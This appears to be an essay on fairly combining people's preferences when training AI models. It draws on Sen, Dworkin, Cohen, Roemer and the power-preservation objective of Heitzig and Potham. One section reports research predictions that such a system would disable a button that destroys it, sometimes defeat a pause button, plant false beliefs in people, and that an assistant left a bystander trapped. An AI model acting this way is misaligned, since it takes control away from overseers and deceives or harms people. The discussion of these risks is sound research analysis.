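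People can still gain by lying about their rankings. Suppose Ana and Ben want the same answer to one prompt and opposite answers to another, and care equally about both prompts. If both are honest, max-quantile gives them their shared favorite on the first prompt and each person's favorite half the time on the second, so each has a reward of 1.5. If Ana pretends not to care about the first prompt, she looks worse off, and max-quantile gives her favorite 73% of the time on the second. She still gets the answer she wants on the first because Ben wants it too. Her true reward rises to 1.73 and Ben's falls to 1.27.

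Alamdari and colleagues expect that no reasonable rule of this kind is strategyproof. They think manipulation would be difficult in practice if the developer inferred people's rewards from their behavior, since Ana would have to act as if she didn't care about the first prompt. But hiding a preference in a survey or a set of comparisons takes much less effort. Elokda and colleagues cite a theorem by Aanund Hylland, which shows that when there are at least three possible outcomes and people can have any preferences, a strategyproof rule that never selects a wasteful outcome must be a random dictatorship.

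## Judging people's capabilities instead of their satisfaction

In the earlier example, a blind user finishes only a third as many tasks as a sighted user in the same computing time. Asking both users how satisfied they are may not reveal the gap, because the blind user may have come to expect little. The economist Amartya Sen proposed comparing people by what they are able to do. He often used a bicycle to explain this, as Crocker recounts in *Functioning and Capability*. The bicycle is a resource, riding it is something a person does, and enjoying the ride is a mental state. Two people can have identical bicycles even if only one of them is able to ride.

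### Why satisfaction misleads in both directions

Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, considered a disabled person who gets half as much utility as someone else from any given income. Maximizing total utility gives the disabled person less income than the other person, while maximin applied to utility gives them more. Sen then supposed that the disabled person is cheerful by nature, or hopes for little, and so has as much utility as anyone else. Maximin now offers no extra help either, although the person still can't move around.

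Sen argues in *The Standard of Living* (1985) that this happens to deprived people in general. They stop wanting what they don't expect to get, so when they don't want something, it may only be because they have no hope of getting it. Philosophers call such desires adaptive preferences. Low satisfaction can also exaggerate how deprived someone is. Some people need champagne and caviar to reach the utility that others get from a sandwich and beer, and maximin applied to utility would give more income to the people with expensive tastes.

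Both errors could affect ratings of a language model. Suppose a Yoruba speaker is used to software that barely handles Yoruba, and rates a model 8 out of 10 although it helps with only two of ten everyday tasks. An English speaker who is used to human assistants rates the model 2, although it helps with eight of the ten. At p = −1, a developer who uses the ratings gives the English speaker 16 times as much weight as the Yoruba speaker, and the ratio is reversed if the developer instead counts the tasks the model helps with.

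### Primary goods and capabilities

Rawls compared people by their primary goods rather than by their satisfaction. Primary goods are things that every rational person presumably wants, such as rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. Having a cheerful temperament or a taste for champagne doesn't change how many of these goods a person has.

But a disability doesn't change that number either, so Rawls's difference principle gives the disabled person in Sen's example no extra income. Sen thought this problem went far beyond a few hard cases, because people's needs vary with their health, climate, work and body size. In one of his examples, the richer of two poor people buys and eats more food but is less well nourished, because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen concludes that the richer person has the lower standard of living. Equal budgets like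 Dworkin's have the same problem unless something else compensates for differences in need.

Functionings are Sen's term for the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished. A capability is the ability to achieve a functioning. Someone who could use a model to read the news but chooses not to has the capability without the functioning. Sen's examples of basic capabilities include the ability to move about, get enough nutrition, have clothes and shelter, and take part in the life of the community. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, his fullest account is the 1999 book *Development as Freedom*.

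### What changes in a power mean

Sen noted that an index of basic capabilities could replace utility in a version of maximin or in a sum, so it can also serve as uᵢ in a power mean.

Suppose a developer has two hours of computing time to divide. The sighted user finishes three tasks an hour and the blind user finishes one. If uᵢ is the number of tasks each person can finish, the formula from the Ana and Ben example gives these results:

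| p | Blind user's time | Blind user's tasks | Sighted user's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 minutes | 0 | 6 |
| 0 | 60 minutes | 1 | 3 |
| −1 | 76 minutes | 1.27 | 2.20 |
| Maximin | 90 minutes | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Complaining makes no difference, because satisfaction doesn't enter the calculation. But measuring capabilities helps the blind user only if p is below zero. At p = 1 the sighted user gets all the time, much as the disabled person in Sen's example gets less income. The Nash rule divides the time equally because it ignores differences in scale, and the disability is a difference in scale here.

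Arrow's objection to maximin still applies. If the blind user needed ten hours to finish one task, maximin would give them 97% of the time, and each person would finish about a fifth of a task.

### Measuring a person's power to attain goals

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives the most developed technical version of this idea for AI. Its AI system considers a wide range of goals that each person might have and tries to keep people able to attain them, without trying to learn what anyone wants.

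A goal is the set of world states that would satisfy it. If the goal is already attained, the person's capability C to attain it is 1. Otherwise, C is a discount factor γₕ times the person's expected capability at the next step. C is roughly the chance of success, reduced for delay. With γₕ = 0.99, a goal the person is certain to reach in ten steps counts as 0.90. The system needs a model of how people would act if they had each goal, including the mistakes they would make.

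The next step combines a person's capabilities into an effective number of attainable goals:

X = Σ C^ζ, where the sum covers all the person's possible goals.

The person's power is log₂ X, measured in bits, so a free choice between two certain outcomes gives one bit of power. The parameter ζ is greater than 1 and favors reliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two coin tosses that lead to four different outcomes gives X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so the person has zero bits of power.

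Heitzig and Potham then combine people's power with

P = −log₂ Σ Xᵢ^(−ξ), where ξ is greater than 0.

For a fixed number of people n, this ranks outcomes the same way as a power mean of the Xᵢ with exponent p = −ξ, because P = ξ log₂ M₋ξ(X) − log₂ n. The exponent is always negative. Heitzig and Potham derive this from several conditions, including that adding an all-powerful person should not change P and that moving some bits of power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one should raise it.

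At ξ = 1, someone with two attainable goals gets 16 times the weight of someone with eight. This setting also partly protects a person's last remaining choice. Suppose everyone can choose between two certain outcomes. Reducing one person to a single outcome can never raise P if only one other person benefits, however many options the beneficiary gains. But it does raise P if two other people each go from two options to five. In general, the rule guarantees this protection when at most 2^ξ − 1 other people benefit, so protecting one person's choice when 100 others would benefit takes a ξ of about 6.7.

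Finally, the system combines P over time and across uncertain futures:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣ^t · 2^(−ηP_t))^ρ],

where t counts steps into the future and E is the average over possible futures. The parameters have these effects:

| Parameter | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|
| γₕ | Goals that take a long time to reach count for more |
| ζ | Reliable ways of reaching goals count for more |
| ξ | The least powerful people get more priority |
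| γᵣ | People's future power counts for more |
| η | The system keeps power more even over time |
| ρ | The system tries harder to reduce uncertainty |
| βᵣ | The system picks the actions with the best scores more consistently |

Heitzig and Potham do not want the system to maximize L regardless of the consequences, because L almost certainly misses some important aspects of power. With a moderate βᵣ, the system favors actions with high scores but does not always choose the one with the highest.

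### Evidence from simulations and simple models

Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested an earlier version of the objective in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They trained a robot in a small simulated grid where a locked door blocked a human. The robot did not know which square the human wanted to reach, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Heitzig and Potham set ξ = 1, but the grid had only one human, so the experiment could not test how the robot would divide power between people.

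The other predictions come from mathematical analysis of simple situations. Heitzig and Potham expect the system to ask for confirmation when people make mistakes. In their example, people err 10% of the time and the system asks once before it acts. They also expect it to avoid offering too many options, although its menus may still be long. With ζ = 2, their formula gives a menu of about 18 options to someone who chooses correctly between two options 95% of the time, and that person would choose wrongly from the longer menu almost half the time.

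Some of the predicted behavior is less welcome. The system would probably disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would usually leave a pause button working, but not if people were likely to press it often or relied heavily on the system. It might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs made their goals easier to reach.

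Experiments with a simpler measure show that an assistant trained to empower one person can disempower others whom its objective leaves out. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measures empowerment by how much a person's actions affect what happens next. The assistant was trained to increase one user's empowerment in small grids that also contained a bystander. In 27–56% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted randomly. In one layout, the assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not have helped the user.

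Yang and colleagues then trained the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original objective had harmed the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals. An equally weighted sum corresponds to p = 1, so these results don't show whether a low p would protect the bystander better.

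### Choosing which goals count

Measuring power removes the need to ask people how satisfied they are, but somebody still has to list the possible goals. Suppose Ana and Ben can each attain four goals, and the developer splits Ben's goal of traveling abroad into eight, one for each destination. Ben's total rises to 11, so at p = −1 Ana gets about 7.6 times his weight, although neither person's life has changed.

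Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this leaves the list open to mistakes and manipulation. They suggest counting every possible state of the world as a goal. That removes the list, but the result then depends on how finely the system's world model divides up those states.

The formula also treats all goals as equally important. Being able to choose among eight wallpaper colors adds as much to X as eight basic freedoms do. For the kidney patient, eating safely is one goal among many. The system would give this goal more importance if it predicted that a wrong answer could kill the patient, since death would remove the patient's other options too. But it might overlook years of discomfort that left those options open. Sen would give capabilities different weights, and accepts that choosing the weights is difficult and depends on culture.

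Heitzig and Potham mention that the system could instead learn which goals people actually have and give those more weight. This would make it more useful, but could bring back the problem of adaptive preferences. If a disabled person has given up hope of leaving the house, the system might learn to give that goal little weight.

### Estimating what people can do

A developer can observe what people do more easily than what they could do. A user who never asks a model for legal advice may not need any, may not know that the model can help, or may be unable to describe the problem. Errors in estimating capabilities, like errors in estimating satisfaction, matter more when p is low. At p = −1, someone who can attain four goals gets four times the intended weight if the developer thinks they can attain only two.

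People can also hide their abilities. When the developer divides two hours of computing time at p = −1, the sighted user gets 44 minutes and finishes 2.20 tasks. If the sighted user works slowly during an assessment and appears to finish only one task an hour, they get 60 minutes and can finish three tasks, while the blind user's total falls from 1.27 to 1.

Tests of ability offer little protection against this. People can fail a test on purpose but can't score above their ability, so a test prevents them from exaggerating their abilities, which would help them when p is positive, but not from understating them, which helps when p is negative. Records of people's own work are harder to manipulate, because someone who pretends to be slow has to leave real tasks unfinished. A developer can also check for a specific barrier, for example by confirming a diagnosis of blindness or which language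 a person speaks.

### Whether people's own judgments should decide

A developer who ignores the Yoruba speaker's high rating because this person has supposedly adapted to bad software is claiming to know better, and may be wrong. The speaker may get help from family with the other eight tasks and not want a machine to do them. Expanding people's options is less paternalistic than choosing for them, since they can ignore the new options. But the power objective can also lead a system to withhold options. Heitzig and Potham expect such a system to refuse people the means to harm themselves unless it estimates that they are very unlikely to do so.

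In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly against using combined preferences as the training target. They argue that people form preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are only evidence of what matters. Combining more preferences doesn't correct judgments that most people get wrong. If most annotators don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, for example, a model trained on their average judgment will probably cause harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it may then be better to prioritize the people most affected by the harm, or even to follow the person who objects most strongly. They would choose such a rule because it leads to good decisions, without treating its score as the definition of a good outcome.

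They propose training each AI system to follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant. People's views still count, because everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate the standards, and a good assistant respects its user's autonomy. Sen likewise accepts that desires are evidence of what people value, but he rejects using the strength of those desires to compare how well off people are.

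I find this a convincing objection to treating ratings as a measure of welfare, but negotiation does not remove the difficulties of combining people's views. Someone still has to decide who takes part and what happens if they disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could follow standards people would hypothetically agree to, but this gives considerable power to whoever works out those standards. Adaptation can also affect negotiations, because people who have come to expect little may accept a worse agreement.

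Developers could set each person's weight according to which tasks that person can complete, and use the person's own comparisons to judge which answers are better for them. The Yoruba speaker would then get extra weight without having to complain, and the developer would not have to decide what a good answer in Yoruba looks like. This would not correct every adaptive preference, since someone who has only ever seen poor detailed answers in Yoruba may still choose the short ones.

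## Discounting dissatisfaction for which people are responsible

A developer who gives people extra weight only for barriers such as blindness or a neglected language ignores tastes, including tastes people can't help. Another approach keeps satisfaction as the measure but discounts any shortfall the person is responsible for. It rests on luck egalitarianism, the view that being worse off gives someone a claim on others only if it results from bad luck rather than their own choices.

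Suppose two users have a reward of 2 and everyone else has 6. One of the two has a reading disability. The other, Louis, used to get 6 from the model until he trained himself to enjoy only elaborate literary prose. At p = −1, each of the two gets nine times as much weight as a user with 6. If the developer holds Louis fully responsible for his taste, it can add the 4 units he gave up back to his reward when it calculates his weight, which then falls to that of a user with 6. If it holds him half responsible, it adds back 2, and he gets 2.25 times that weight. The model still learns from his comparisons which answers he likes.

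### Champagne tastes

Louis is a character in Ronald Dworkin's *What Is Equality?* (1981), which argues against making people equal in welfare. Dworkin begins with a father writing a will. One child is blind and another is a playboy with expensive tastes. Both need more money than their siblings to be equally satisfied, but only the blind child seems to deserve a larger share. Louis is a clearer case than the playboy, because he deliberately teaches himself to need old claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare. These examples are part of Dworkin's case for equalizing resources instead, as in his island auction.

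Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, agreed that other people should not have to bear the burden of a deliberately cultivated taste, but thought Dworkin had rejected welfare too soon. Arneson would equalize opportunities for welfare. Each person entering adulthood faces a tree of possible choices, and each path through it leads to some expected level of preference satisfaction. Opportunities are equal when everyone's best path leads to the same level, as does everyone's second-best path, and so on. If Ana and Ben could both reach 8 and Ben gambles his way down to 3, he has no claim to compensation, though he would have one if his best path led only to 5. People who are bad at finding or following good paths, through no fault of their own, should get better options to make up for it.

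Arneson also distinguishes two meanings of responsibility for a preference. If it means that the person controlled everything that shaped the preference, nobody is ever responsible. If it means that the person could change the preference now with some effort, people still have a claim to help with whatever gap would remain after a reasonable effort to adapt. For example, someone whose satisfaction is 2 and who could learn to reach 5, when others have 6, could ask for help with the remaining 1.

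### What people choose and what befalls them

Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, also disagreed with Dworkin about which disadvantages should be compensated. Suppose two people each need twice the usual income to be as well off as others. One buys food at an expensive London store because he can't be bothered to walk to the market, and the other has to pay for kidney dialysis. Cohen would help only the second, because the first could easily avoid the cost.

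Dworkin would agree about those two, but not about Paul and Fred. Paul loves photography, which he can't afford, and Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul could afford to fish as easily as Fred does, so under Dworkin's envy test he gets no compensation. But Paul hates fishing and can't help it, so Cohen would subsidize his photography.

Another of Cohen's examples is a problem for anyone who measures only what people are able to do. A man can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards, which an expensive medicine would prevent. The reason to buy him the medicine is to prevent the pain, since he can already move his arms well. Cohen therefore counts both resources and welfare as forms of advantage. Clayton (2000), in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, replies on Dworkin's behalf that the envy test can cover this case, since the man would prefer to have other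 people's freedom from pain.

Discounting cultivated tastes can penalize people who used to expect too little. Dworkin's character Jude starts with very modest desires, reads Hemingway and develops a taste for bullfights, but he still needs less money than other people to be equally satisfied. Cohen points out that equal opportunity for welfare would keep Jude poor, because he could have stayed content with less. The Yoruba speaker who rated a poor model 8 out of 10 would be in the same position after learning what a good model can do, because the developer would treat the new dissatisfaction as chosen and discount it. Cohen avoids this by also considering how few resources Jude has. Arneson instead measures welfare by the preferences people would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly. By that standard, the speaker's old contentment would count for less than the rating of 8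 suggested.

### Tastes people identify with

Dworkin answered Cohen in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000). According to Clayton, Dworkin first argued that nobody's tastes are entirely chosen. Louis chose to cultivate his, but only because of a deeper conviction he did not choose. If people were responsible only for what they chose, they would never be responsible for their tastes, and Cohen's view would become equality of welfare again.

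Dworkin's main reply was that people should bear the cost of tastes that fit their own convictions about how to live, wherever those tastes came from. Someone who finds Mozart more interesting than hip-hop, for example, would sound strange asking for compensation for the bad luck of thinking so. He made an exception for tastes that people disown, as when someone can't bear tap water but sees no good reason for the aversion and would like to be rid of it.

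Clayton develops this into a test. People can claim to be worse off than someone else only if they think so by the standards they use in their own lives. Suppose Michael and David both love football, and then Michael acquires a more expensive taste for cricket. Michael's welfare falls, but he is glad of the change and thinks his life is now better than David's. It would be odd to compensate him for what he considers good luck.

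However, people can value a taste and still regret its price. Arneson imagines two poor tribes whose religious ceremonies use different cacti. If one cactus suddenly becomes expensive, the tribe that uses it can ask for a larger subsidy without disowning its religion. Cohen makes the same distinction about music lovers, who would keep their taste but would happily avoid its cost.

Cohen's theory would not compensate people for every burden they did not choose. A believer may feel guilty because of a religion they did not choose, yet think the guilt is right. The theory would not compensate them, because they would not choose to be without the guilt. By the same test, a user who thinks people ought to be repelled by machine-written text would get no extra weight for being repelled.

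*Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (Knight, 2009) describes how Cohen moved further from Dworkin in 2004. Cohen now distinguished tastes that rest on a judgment of value from "brute" tastes, such as his own liking for Diet Coke. He thought it unreasonable to expect people to give up or avoid a taste they believe in, so he would compensate them for its cost even if they had chosen to develop it. Dworkin had treated people's belief in their tastes as a reason not to compensate them.

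| Who has a claim? | Dworkin | Cohen, 1989 | Cohen, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louis, who cultivated a taste he values | No | No | Yes, unless he did it out of snobbery |
| Paul, who can't help loving photography | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone who can't help hating tap water and wishes they didn't | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Knight objects that Cohen's later view gives almost everyone a claim. Anyone who deliberately cultivates a taste must see some value in doing so, and even someone who tries Diet Coke out of curiosity judges that it is worth trying. The view then comes very close to equality of welfare, which the example of Louis was supposed to refute. A developer who applied Cohen's later view would keep nearly all of the extra weight that a low-p objective gives to hard-to-please people.

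### Roemer's procedure

The economist John Roemer proposed a method that does not require anyone to trace the history of each taste. It has four steps:

1. List the circumstances for which people are not responsible, such as disability or native language, and sort people into types that share them.
2. Rank the people within each type by something for which they are at least partly responsible, such as effort.
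3. Compare people at the same percentile of different types.
4. At each percentile, find the type with the lowest reward. Choose the policy that makes the average of these lowest rewards as high as possible.

The ranking is within types because circumstances also affect how hard people try. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) gives an example from hiring, with years of education as effort and gender as circumstance. The method ranks a woman's education only against that of other women. Opportunities are fully equal under a policy φ when

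F^φ(· | c, π) = F^φ(· | c′, π)

for every percentile π and any two types c and c′, where F is the distribution of outcomes. Few policies will achieve this exactly, which is why the fourth step looks for the best available one.

Suppose a model serves three English speakers and three Yoruba speakers, who differ in how long they have practiced using it. There are fewer guides in Yoruba, so Yoruba speakers practice less. Policy 1 improves the model's English and Policy 2 improves its Yoruba.

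| User | Hours of practice | Reward, Policy 1 | Reward, Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, least practice | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| English, middle | 30 | 8 | 6 |
| English, most practice | 60 | 10 | 7 |
| Yoruba, least practice | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Yoruba, middle | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Yoruba, most practice | 12 | 5 | 7 |

Maximin chooses Policy 1, because its lowest reward is 3 and Policy 2's is 2. Roemer's method compares the two least practiced users, then the two in the middle, then the two most practiced. The lower rewards in these pairs are 3, 4 and 5 under Policy 1, for an average of 4. Under Policy 2 they are 2, 5 and 7, for an average of 4.67, so the method chooses Policy 2. This choice gives a lower reward to the English speaker who hardly practiced and higher rewards to Yoruba speakers who practiced a lot by the standards of their type.

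No value of p would have produced this choice, because Policy 1 has the higher average (5.5 against 5.2) and the higher power mean at every p of 1 or less.

The list of circumstances has a similar effect to p. The method maximizes the average reward if everyone belongs to a single type, and becomes maximin if each person is a separate type. Both extremes lead to Policy 1 here, and only dividing people by language leads to Policy 2. Whatever the developer leaves off the list counts as the person's own responsibility, so Paul would get no help unless the developer thought to list a love of photography as a circumstance.

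### What a developer would need to know

A developer would need data on people's circumstances to use such a filter in training, and ordinary preference datasets may lack it. Including more circumstances also leaves fewer people of each type. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 types, so 10,000 raters would average about ten per type, too few to estimate percentiles well.

The developer would also need to decide which preferences people are responsible for. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) distinguishes responsibility for what people control from responsibility for what they choose. A user who could have unlearned a taste, but never thought about it, had control over it without choosing it. Age matters too, because many tastes date from childhood, and Stanford University's guide to equal opportunity for welfare notes that young children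 who would rather play than study don't seem responsible for that choice.

Lying is less of a problem for Roemer's method than for maximin if people act alone. With 1,000 people in each type and rewards from 0 to 10, one person's false reward can change a policy's score by at most 0.01, compared with up to 10 under maximin. But a whole type can gain by lying together. If all three English speakers in the example report a tenth of their true rewards, they appear worse off than the Yoruba speakers at every level of practice, and Policy 1 wins by 0.7 to 0.5.

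People could also misstate their type. English speakers who posed as Yoruba speakers and reported low rewards could get the extra weight for themselves. If they instead reported their high rewards honestly, they would make the real Yoruba speakers look better served than they are. Claims about upbringing would be much harder to check than claims about language.

Machine learning researchers have discussed these ideas mainly as ways to judge decisions about people, such as hiring and university admissions. The survey *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) found no earlier work that had put luck egalitarianism into operation. The 2018 paper's formal version of Roemer's condition seems to contradict this, unless the survey counted only working systems. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) calls the idea attractive but says that choice is difficult to separate from circumstance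 in practice. It presents Roemer's approach as a way around this, as does *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021). *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) suggests using luck egalitarianism to decide how far an outcome may depend on a given feature of a person, and notes that egalitarians disagree about which features people are responsible for.

None of these papers applies luck egalitarianism or Roemer's method to a power mean of learned rewards. Moving from hiring to training is not straightforward, because an employer can rank applicants by years of education, but a developer with only comparisons of answers has no obvious measure of effort. The developer could rank people within each type by their rewards, but this would treat people as responsible for all of their noise, false reports and unchosen tastes.

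### Excluding preferences by their content

A developer can also leave out some preferences because of what they are about, whether or not people chose them. Harsanyi, although a utilitarian, argued in 1977 that sadism, envy, resentment and malice should not count toward social welfare. Rawls similarly objected to counting the pleasure people take in discriminating against others. Cohen thought this objection defeats simple equality of welfare, but that an egalitarian can respond by counting only inoffensive welfare.

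Dworkin's proposal covers more. He divided preferences into three kinds:

- Personal preferences concern a person's own experiences and situation.
- Political preferences concern what other people should get. They include kind ones, such as wanting a friend to do well.
- Impersonal preferences concern neither, such as wanting science to advance or a distant forest to survive.

He argued that the most defensible versions of equality of welfare would count only the personal ones, although he rejected those versions too.

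The question matters more when p is low. Suppose Hugo gets 6 from the model's answers to his own questions, but loses 5 because it also helps a religious minority he dislikes. His recorded reward is 1. At p = −1, he gets 36 times as much weight as someone with a reward of 6, and the model can raise his reward by treating the minority worse. Without the malicious preference, his reward would be 6, and he would get the same weight as anyone else with that reward.

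Kind preferences can also distort the result. If ten friends want Ana to get whatever she wants, her wishes count eleven times in the objective, while those of someone without friends count only once.

A simple way to apply Dworkin's rule is to have people judge only answers to their own questions. But this would also exclude the objection of someone who sees a model help a stalker find a victim, which may be good evidence of harm. Excluding only malicious judgments would keep that objection, but the developer would have to judge people's motives, and Hugo could claim to dislike only the style of the answers.

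### Harshness, shame and free will

Elizabeth Anderson made the best-known case against luck egalitarianism in her 1999 article *What Is the Point of Equality?* She objects, among other things, that the theory would have us abandon people who make bad choices. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) gives her example of people who look after dependents instead of working full-time for pay. Because they chose this, under the theory they would seem to have to bear the consequences. The paper also reports a reply by Thaysen and Albertsen, who think people should bear the consequences of choices that create disadvantages, but not of choices that only affect who suffers them. The dependents need care in any case, so those who provide it can still ask for compensation.

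That reply doesn't help someone who was simply reckless. Cohen can say that we should help such a person out of charity, even if justice doesn't require it, and he allows other values to limit equality. A developer could likewise discount Louis's complaints about prose style, but never a complaint from anyone whose health or safety is at risk.

Anderson also found the theory demeaning, because it helps people on the ground that they are inferior in talent or looks. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff argued in 1998 that people may have to reveal things they are ashamed of in order to show that a disadvantage is not their fault. Someone who can't find work when jobs are plentiful has to convince officials that they have no skills anyone wants. A user who reads poorly would have to admit it to a developer to get extra weight.

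Cohen accepts that collecting such information could be intolerably intrusive. He thinks this is a reason to limit how far a government pursues equality, not evidence that the theory is wrong about what equality is. A developer still faces the practical problem. Arneson suggests a gentler approach in a 1995 postscript. A guardrail at a cliff edge protects careless visitors without asking anyone to prove they are careless. A model could similarly offer every user a plain-language version of each answer.

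The last objection is that people don't choose their tastes. Arneson concedes that if everything people do is determined in a way that rules out responsibility, equal opportunity for welfare becomes plain equality of welfare. Cohen says that political philosophy may be unable to avoid the problem of free will, but that choice comes in degrees, and people have less cause for complaint the more they knew when they chose. This fits a partial discount like the one that gave Louis 2.25 times the usual weight, although nobody has a way to measure how large the discount should be.

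People like Louis may also be rare. Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, points out that it seems irrational to choose a taste that is more expensive to satisfy. The extra weight that a low-p objective gives hard-to-satisfy people would not change that. Suppose Ana and Ben each get half the prompts and a reward of 0.5. If Ana really becomes half as easy to satisfy, her share of the prompts at p = −1 rises to 59%, but her reward falls to 0.29. If she only pretends to, her reward rises to 0.59. A developer therefore has more reason to worry about people who fake an expensive taste than about people who cultivate one.
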